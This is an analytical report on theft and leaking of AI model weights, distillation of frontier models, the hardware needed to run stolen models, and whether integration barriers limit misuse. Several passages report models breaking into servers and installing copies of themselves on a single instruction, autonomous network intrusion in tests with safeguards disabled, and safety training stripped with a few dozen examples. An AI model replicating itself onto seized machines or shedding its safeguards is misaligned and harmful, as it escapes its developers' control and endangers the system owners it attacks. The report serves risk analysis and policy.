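The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. The report concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, so the theft of NovelAI's image-generation model does not contradict this finding. LLaMA and Miqu leaked through people who had probably received them lawfully, or through someone close to those people.

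Thieves can also steal an AI company's trade secrets or gain access to a model without taking the model file. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets to benefit two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic began investigating claims that unauthorised users had reached Mythos, a model it restricts because of its hacking ability, according to Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems*. If the claims were true, those users could ask the model questions until Anthropic shut them out, but they did not have the model file.

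In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Tampering with those models would have been more serious than stealing them, since they are free anyway and a poisoned copy could reach everyone who downloads it. The company ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse the attack, so that no stolen credentials left its network.

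### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI rents out computers on which more than 10,000 customers run and adapt AI models. On 6 October 2026 it found that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first public notice, three days later, the company reported no sign that the intruders had touched customers' models or datasets.

That turned out to be too optimistic. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used this access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. On 9 November the company published a fuller account, acknowledging that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in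 Weeks* (2026) attributes these losses to the first break-in, whereas *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) links the datasets and other AI-related data to the second.

*警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) explains that the "incomplete models" were unfinished weights. They may be of little use to a thief. Fireworks has not named the models or their owners, but much of its business is running and adapting models that anyone can download. A half-trained adaptation of a free model gives a thief little beyond the free model, unless the customer trained it on private data that the thief could recover. Nobody has reported seeing the stolen weights for sale, published or in use.

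The credentials and data did more damage, as three customers found:

- Uber said that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud system that Uber had built for it, and that Uber's alerts never went off.
- Cursor, which makes programming tools, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents. The records contained unprotected credentials, which led to a tampered programming extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, describes both this case and Uber's.
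- Notion, a maker of workplace software, said that the intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of its customers' workspaces. Most of the transcripts could not be attributed to anyone, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

Fireworks found no evidence that anyone had taken prompts or answers from its main service, which does not store them by default. Its investigation was still under way in November, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

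Fireworks attributes the attack to a financially motivated group and links it to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal the credentials that customers use to reach AI models and resell the access. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves. Criminals who steal access get a complete, up-to-date model, and the victim pays to run it. They have little reason to steal its weights too, since they would have to find and pay for the computers themselves.

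No later theft of model weights was publicly known by early December 2026. This is limited evidence that none occurred, because Fireworks needed a month to establish that intruders had reached weights, and a quieter thief might never be noticed.

### Copying without the file

Distillation is a way to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. The copier sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers, and trains its own model on these pairs. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive word fragment of the recorded answer. Answers that include the reasoning are more useful because the copy learns a method as well as a result. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the Stanford team did the same with OpenAI's answers to make Alpaca.

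The copier still needs a capable model to start from and the computers to train it, and it gets only the abilities that its questions bring out. But it can ask those questions as a paying customer, without breaking into anything.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each announced that others had distilled their models in this way. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and blamed Chinese companies, while Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries.

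On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation, saying that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. The details in the table come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

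| Company | American models it allegedly questioned | What it allegedly used the answers for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Several versions of Claude, Gemini 2.5 and GPT, and Grok 4 | Legal work, written reasoning, operating other software |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Its Kimi K2 and K3 models, especially coding and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and automated tasks in its Qwen models |
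| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and automated tasks in its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Written reasoning |

According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, Moonshot used 18 American models. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers, spread their requests over pools of accounts and stripped out data that could identify them. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

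Though large for a customer, these numbers are small compared with the data used in a training run. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. The answers probably matter most later in training, when the model already knows a great deal and the company is teaching it to reason, write code or carry out tasks. Most of the abilities on the agencies' list are of this kind.

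Release dates also limit how much the accused companies could have gained from their rivals' models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025, before GPT-5, Grok 4 or any of the listed versions of Claude existed. Answers from those models can only have been used to train later DeepSeek models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about five weeks to collect answers from Fable 5 and train on them. That may be enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but Moonshot can't have built most of K3 that way.

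The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run.

### What the accused companies and China replied

None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The public replies came from the Chinese government. An embassy spokesperson called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to its own technological strength but did not address any of the claims about individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

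China's commerce ministry had already rejected the accusation about Kimi K3 that summer. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), outside researchers made a better objection, that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some also pointed to K3's technical innovations.

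The agencies' list is much more detailed than the accusation those researchers were answering, but it omits the underlying logs, so outsiders still cannot check it. Large-scale distillation probably took place, since three competing companies had reported it separately. How much it contributed to any particular Chinese model is unknown.

The six companies count as nonstate actors if they act for themselves. The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation, but they present no direct evidence that the government ordered it. Either way, the companies are rich and have many specialists and chips, so their success is poor evidence that a criminal group could copy a leading model by the same method.

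### From a copied model to everyone

A criminal group does not need to distil a model itself if somebody else publishes a distilled one. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. The American company whose model was copied has no control over the people who run the copy. A White House memo of April 2026, described by Axios, warned that distilled models can lose the safeguards of the originals while appearing to match them at a fraction of the cost.

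Most of the attackers who used ARTEX relied on DeepSeek's models, but nobody has shown that their attacks depended on abilities copied from an American model. Many users probably rented the models from DeepSeek or another company instead of running the weights themselves.

The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. A copier who knew about this would move to another account. But SecureWorld notes that a legitimate customer who uses a model heavily can look much like a copier, and would not know why the answers had become worse.

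Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote the April memo, argued that foreign models built this way may not keep up as detection improves. That is plausible for future models, but better detection would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### AI computers from downed drones

Some AI models leave their owners' control when an enemy recovers the weapon that carries them. Ukrainian forces regularly recover Russian drones, and since 2023 analysts have found small computers made by the American company Nvidia in some of them. The Lancet attack drone carried one from Nvidia's Jetson family, which engineers use to run image recognition on robots and cameras. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described another Russian attack drone, the V2U, with a Chinese-made minicomputer built around a newer Jetson module. The agency said the drone could search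 for and choose targets by itself, and navigate by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground.

Ukraine has published mostly a list of parts and an account of what the drone does. From the hardware, an analyst can learn, for example, where Russia buys its electronics and how large a model the computer could hold. Whether an analyst could read the model itself is harder to predict. The weights have to be stored on the drone because it must work without a connection, and an analyst could copy them from an unprotected drive. Jetson modules can encrypt their storage and refuse altered software, but the drone's maker has to turn these protections on. Ukraine has not published any weights or said in detail what it recovered.

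Someone who recovered a model could run it on another board of the same type, which Nvidia sells to the public from about $250. The hardware is therefore much less of an obstacle than a captured helicopter was. The model would still need a suitable camera and software to turn its detections into steering commands, and it would recognise only the kinds of target Russian engineers had trained it on.

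No nonstate group is publicly known to have reused an AI module or model from a captured drone. State armies capture most of these drones and study them to improve their own defences and weapons. A militia that wanted a drone to recognise vehicles would also find it easier to start with a free image-recognition model, because such models come with instructions and tools for training them on new pictures.

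### Most models do not have to leak

Openly published models reach far more people than any of these leaks did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, although many are small variations on others. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantised (compressed) versions on home computers, and model developers now often do the compression themselves. Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026 with instructions and quantised copies ready for home use, work that volunteers had to do for LLaMA in 2023.

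Users can remove a published model's safeguards almost as easily. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples could do this within minutes. An earlier experiment, which Gomes also cites, needed only ten examples and less than $0.20. It also worked on one of OpenAI's closed models, because OpenAI let customers train the model further through its service.

Gomes concludes from this that restricting open-weight models misses the real weakness, and that it could drive people to unmonitored services and smuggled chips. The first argument is only half right, because although the experiment shows that closed models are also vulnerable, a company that offers such training can inspect the examples, withdraw the altered model and close the account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things once someone has downloaded it. The second argument is stronger,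 since a restriction in one country would not affect open-weight models published elsewhere, and the best ones are now Chinese.

In late 2026 the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. The research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025. Such estimates depend on the test used, and companies tend to tune their models for well-known tests, so the lag in practical work may be longer. The estimates also leave out stronger models that the leading American companies have not released.

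The value of a stolen model depends on how long freely downloadable models take to match it. They would probably match an ordinary commercial model within a year, and a thief could already rent or steal access to such a model without taking its weights. A theft would matter most for a model that its developer restricts or has not released, such as Mythos, because the thief could use it without supervision before anything comparable was available to download.

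## Will hardware needs and integration hold back stolen AI models?

A stolen model is worth most before free models catch up with it, so a thief would want to use it quickly. The thief would need computers that can run it and a way to turn its answers into money, access or damage. How much these needs would hold the thief back depends partly on how much memory the model requires and partly on how much expert work it can do by itself.

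### Memory and rent

A computer that runs a model normally keeps all of its weights in memory. The space they take up follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Since a byte has eight bits, a model with a trillion weights at four bits each takes up 500 gigabytes. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but a trillion weights is a realistic figure, since Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 has about that many.

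Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven would hold the model's 500 gigabytes of weights with 60 gigabytes to spare. But the model also needs working memory for the text it is handling, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous conversations. Manufacturers commonly sell servers with eight H100s, which would leave 140 gigabytes for working memory.

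Two H100s rent for $5 to $8 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Eight would cost $20 to $32 an hour, or about $14,000 to $23,000 for a month of continuous use. That is a lot for a hobbyist but not for an established gang. The Russian broker in the Williams case promised an average of up to $500,000 for each exploit component, enough to rent the eight chips for almost two years at the higher price.

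| Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte chips, with working room | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 GB | None; a good gaming card is enough | None |
| 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 1 (an older A100) | $1–2 |
| 122 billion | 8 | 122 GB | 2 | $5–8 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 8 | $20–32 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 16 | $40–64 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 32 | $80–128 |
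| 5 trillion | 4 | 2,500 GB | 40 | $100–160 |

Air and colleagues ran models of the two smaller sizes. Their 122-billion-weight model took up about 119 gigabytes, close to what the formula gives at eight bits per weight. The prices for the larger models are multiples of Air and colleagues' price for two H100s. They are probably too low for any model that needs more than eight chips, because the thief would also need fast links between servers and someone who could set them up.

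### What would change the bill

Quantisation is the most direct way to cut memory use, since halving the bits per weight halves the memory the weights need. Models usually lose little quality at four bits but a great deal at one or two, so a thief already using four bits cannot save much more memory this way.

Hardware needs also depend on the model's design. Many large models use only a small part of their weights at any moment. The 122-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba that Air and colleagues ran uses about 10 billion for each word fragment it produces. The user can keep the rest in a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper than a data-centre chip's. Someone willing to wait longer for answers could therefore run a large model on less expensive equipment.

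Small models are also getting better. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND compared more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size a model needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. The score was 35 per cent on a set of six tests, and the best model reached 52 per cent, so the finding applies to middling performance. Puri also warns that developers may tune models for such tests. If the trend held, in two years free models with ten billion weights, small enough for a laptop, could match today's trillion-weight model. A stolen model would stay the same size, but whoever held it could use distillation to train a smaller model on its answers, with more work and some loss of ability.

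Consumer machines are also becoming more capable. Air and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the best current-generation gaming cards can run models of up to 40 billion weights. Puri points out that MacBooks have gained speed and memory bandwidth with each generation, and that export rules do not restrict them.

The hardware cost also depends on how many copies of a model an attacker wants to run. Puri broke past disinformation campaigns, targeted email frauds, voice-cloning scams and faked pictures into tasks, then estimated the computing power an AI model would need for them. Ten V100s, a type of data-centre chip that dates from 2017, would provide more than the highest estimate for any campaign in the study. Puri says that anyone could buy ten on eBay for thousands of dollars. The estimates assume models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully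 shown that such models are good enough for these tasks.

A gang that wants to break into a few dozen companies needs one server to run a stolen model, and can use it to attack several targets at once. A company would need thousands of chips to sell the model to millions of customers, as would a government to train a successor to it.

According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), file size protects weights from theft less than many people assumed, because thieves willing to repair the model afterwards could compress it 16 to 100 times and smuggle it out in days instead of months. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested the method mainly on small models.

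### Computers that someone else pays for

A thief may not have to pay for the chips. Criminals who steal and resell access to AI models already run up large bills for their victims, and they could use stolen cloud accounts to rent servers in the same way.

Air and colleagues tested whether a model could find its own computers. With a single instruction, they told an open-weight model to break into a server, extract the login details and install a working copy of itself there. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts it did not refuse. In another experiment, a single instruction led the model to make a chain of three copies, spreading from a rented machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cannot copy its own weights, installed a larger Qwen model in 81 per cent of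 the attempts it did not refuse.

The servers were easy targets, each with one simple flaw, no security software, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Each also had a suitable chip, and Air and colleagues think finding exposed servers with such chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A worm carrying a trillion-weight model would need servers with about eight H100s apiece. Few of those are open to the internet, and owners who pay that much for a machine are likely to notice someone else using it. So hardware still limits how far a large model could spread by itself, but it wouldn't stop a thief from running one.

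### Locking a model to approved chips

Some researchers want to restore the tie between software and hardware by building models that run only on approved chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists this among its measures against the spread of dangerous models. Someone who obtained leaked weights could not easily run them without the approved chips.

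Locking a model to particular chips is a stronger protection than encryption. A company can encrypt stored weights so that only its own machines can read them, much as drone makers can with Nvidia's small Jetson computers. That makes the weights harder to steal, but someone who copies the decrypted weights can run them anywhere. A chip-locked model would have to fail on other machines even if its decrypted weights were copied.

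In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave such locks their lowest grade for readiness, which they reserve for measures that lack "even functional prototypes". That grade may be out of date, but the underlying difficulty remains. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, which any chip can do. A lock would have to make the weights depend on some secret in the approved chip, and a thief could probably retrain the model to work without that secret, since people already undo the safety training of open-weight models in a similar way.

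The earlier cases give little reason for optimism either, since criminals bypassed the licence check in Cobalt Strike. The hardware dependence that held was a physical one, in Stuxnet, whose payload needed real centrifuges that no edit to the code could supply.

Other proposals would control the chips rather than the model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and add geolocation to the chips, so that terrorists and small hostile states cannot get them. Barnett and colleagues consider shipment tracking feasible now, but put location tracking built into the chips in the same lowest category as chip-locked models.

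The comparison with uranium works better for training a model than for running a stolen one. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Running a stolen model takes about eight, which a thief can rent by the hour. Geolocation would show where a chip is but not which model it is running. Governments could in principle require cloud companies to check what their customers run. A limit on computing power alone would block legitimate users before it stopped criminals, because Puri found that ordinary business and research tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, need more computing than any of the frauds and disinformation campaigns in the study.

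Barnett and colleagues hope that governments could leave home computers out of any such system unless advanced models had already spread, which could happen through a leak of weights. Limiting the use of consumer computers is another measure they consider far from ready.

### The case that integration will hold

The integration barrier is clearest in military targeting. An army that wants AI to find targets needs drones, satellites or intercepted calls to supply information, secure links to carry it, and current records to compare it with. It also needs trained staff to check the model's suggestions and someone with a weapon close enough to act. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes targeting and surveillance systems as helping a force use its sensors and manage what they gather. Stealing a commercial model does not provide those sensors.

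They add that such models do poorly on tasks outside their training data, which is why AI companies are adapting them for armies with military data. Anyone who stole an adapted model would get some of the benefit of that data, but the model would be fitted to one army's sensors and report formats, and a militia has different ones.

Khlaaf and colleagues nonetheless worry about armed adversaries using commercial models. Developers train these models on personal information from websites and data brokers, which Khlaaf and colleagues argue could help an adversary identify and track people. A model might help a group identify someone, but to attack that person the group would also need their current location, which a model trained months earlier cannot provide. Groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis are better placed than most to use a targeting model, since they have drones, trained crews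 and a state that shares intelligence with them.

The best evidence that the barrier holds in laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) followed 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. However, a trial of that size can miss a modest benefit, and AI companies have since released much stronger models.

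*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's checks on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. The checks included questions on tacit knowledge and on finding faults in biological experiments, and the best models came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. Yet in the trial, at about the same time, novices who could consult models still did no better at the bench. Knowing the likely cause of a failed experiment helps only a person who has noticed what went wrong and has the skill to do it properly the next time. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme suffered from the same lack of practice.

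Zhang also notes that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply skill and knowledge and save time, but it can't supply trustworthy members, a workshop or a laboratory. Integration should therefore remain hardest for plans that depend on people and facilities, such as building a chemical weapons plant.

### The case that models remove the barrier

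In all the earlier cases, people had to supply the skill that a leaked file lacked. An AI model may supply the skill itself.

The strongest evidence for this comes from hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do the same.

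AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two of OpenAI's models had broken into this network without human help in every run they completed.

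GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Besides running existing hacking programs, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. AISI's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

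Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

The models were tested without safeguards, and a thief could run a stolen copy the same way. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests on the company's servers, and copying the weights would not copy them. The rest come from training, which a thief could reverse with a small number of examples. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that, because the safeguards were missing, the results do not describe the models that OpenAI's customers use. In this respect, the results are a better guide to a stolen GPT-6.2 Astra than to the public one.

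The other two conditions do make real attacks harder. A thief would have to get the access that the setup error provided in another way, perhaps by tricking an employee or buying a password. Defenders would also have 15 hours to notice the intrusion and cut it off. But many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and many have weaker protection than Zero Energy.

If GPT-6.2 Astra had a trillion weights, and a thief ran it at four bits on eight rented H100s as fast as OpenAI does, a median run would cost about $310 to $490 in rent. These assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that an attack with stolen weights would not be cheaper than one through a paid account. The advantage of stealing the weights would be avoiding OpenAI's safeguards and the risk of having an account closed.

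The skill that a model supplies still has limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. A criminal who stole GPT-6 Astra would probably not get a reliable supply of exploits as good as Coruna's, but most of the criminals in the earlier cases managed without them.

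### Attackers who already use free models

Attackers have already started to use AI agents against real organisations without stealing any weights. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking programs, mainly ARTEX, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and learned immediately from their failures.

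In the same account, however, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents used. It also found the attacks noisy and thought that ordinary security measures could prevent nearly all of them. So the agents have mostly made attacks faster and cheaper. It is less clear whether they have also turned complete novices into capable intruders, because the agency did not say how skilled the people behind the attacks were.

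A stolen frontier model would presumably help these attackers most against well-defended organisations. Free models are already good enough to attack the many organisations that have left a key exposed or a system without a password.

### Networks, frauds and laboratories

Hacking suits a model because all of the work happens on computers. If an attempt fails, the failure is clear within seconds, and the model can try something else with almost no effort. People acquire tacit knowledge in much the same way, and the Astra models did a fast version of this in their experiments on Zero Energy. Software that a model writes also works the same way for someone who stole the model as for anyone else.

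A laboratory experiment may take days and use up materials that are expensive or attract attention. A model advising a novice has only the information that the novice notices, measures and reports, and the novice must carry out each new attempt. Better models may give better advice, and cameras could show them more of the work, but neither would make bacteria grow faster or precursor chemicals easier to buy.

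Fraud is closer to hacking, since the criminal needs convincing words, voices and pictures. Puri cites an experiment in which open-weight models with as few as seven billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. A fraudster therefore has little reason to steal a large one. People still do most of the harder parts of fraud, such as moving the money without getting caught.

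Industrial sabotage falls somewhere between hacking and laboratory work in its need for hardware and integration. The pro-Russian activists who broke into water plants could reach the control screen but did not understand what the settings did. A model that can read manuals and explain a control screen could supply some of that knowledge, so this barrier may be one of the first to weaken. The model could also write the code for a precise attack like Stuxnet, but the attackers would still have to find a plant to test it on.

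### Do stolen models expire?

No patch can reach a stolen model, and its developer can no longer update its filters or shut it down.

A stolen model can become more capable after the theft, even if its weights never change. It can look up flaws published after its training ended, and a better program for planning its work and running its tools can raise its success rate. Air and colleagues cite a study in which small open-weight models with well-designed programs of this kind matched the best models on some hacking tasks.

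A stolen model's targets can change, though, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that the older one would have exploited. On 3 November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC announced three weeks later is consistent with this, because those attacks used familiar weaknesses.

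Dave Chismon of the NCSC is less hopeful about defenders. He thinks they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks will probably grow faster than automated defences (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, whereas a defender's agent could shut down a hospital's systems. Defenders also have to install the fixes, and an old stolen model would easily find machines whose owners had not.

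For hacking, then, a stolen model would probably lose value gradually. In April 2026, the best model in AISI's tests succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a weakly defended network. By November, a newer model was breaking into a hardened network every time. A copy stolen in April would still work just as well at the end of the year, but it would no longer be exceptional. Zhang estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year, somewhat longer than the three months Epoch AI estimated in October 2025.

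A theft could still matter a great deal in a model's early months. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it gave selected organisations time to repair their software before attackers had a model as capable. A theft in that period would end their head start and let attackers use the model to exploit flaws that defenders had not yet fixed. It would be more like leaking a zero-day than leaking an exploit that already had a patch.

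Help with chemistry or biology would not expire in the same way, because nobody can patch a chemical reaction or a human body. Governments can control ingredients, stockpile medicines and ask DNA suppliers to screen orders, but these measures take years and cover only some dangers. A copy of a mid-2025 model would presumably help a novice in ten years as little as it helped the people in the trial. If a later model did help, a stolen copy would keep helping for as long as someone had a computer to run it.
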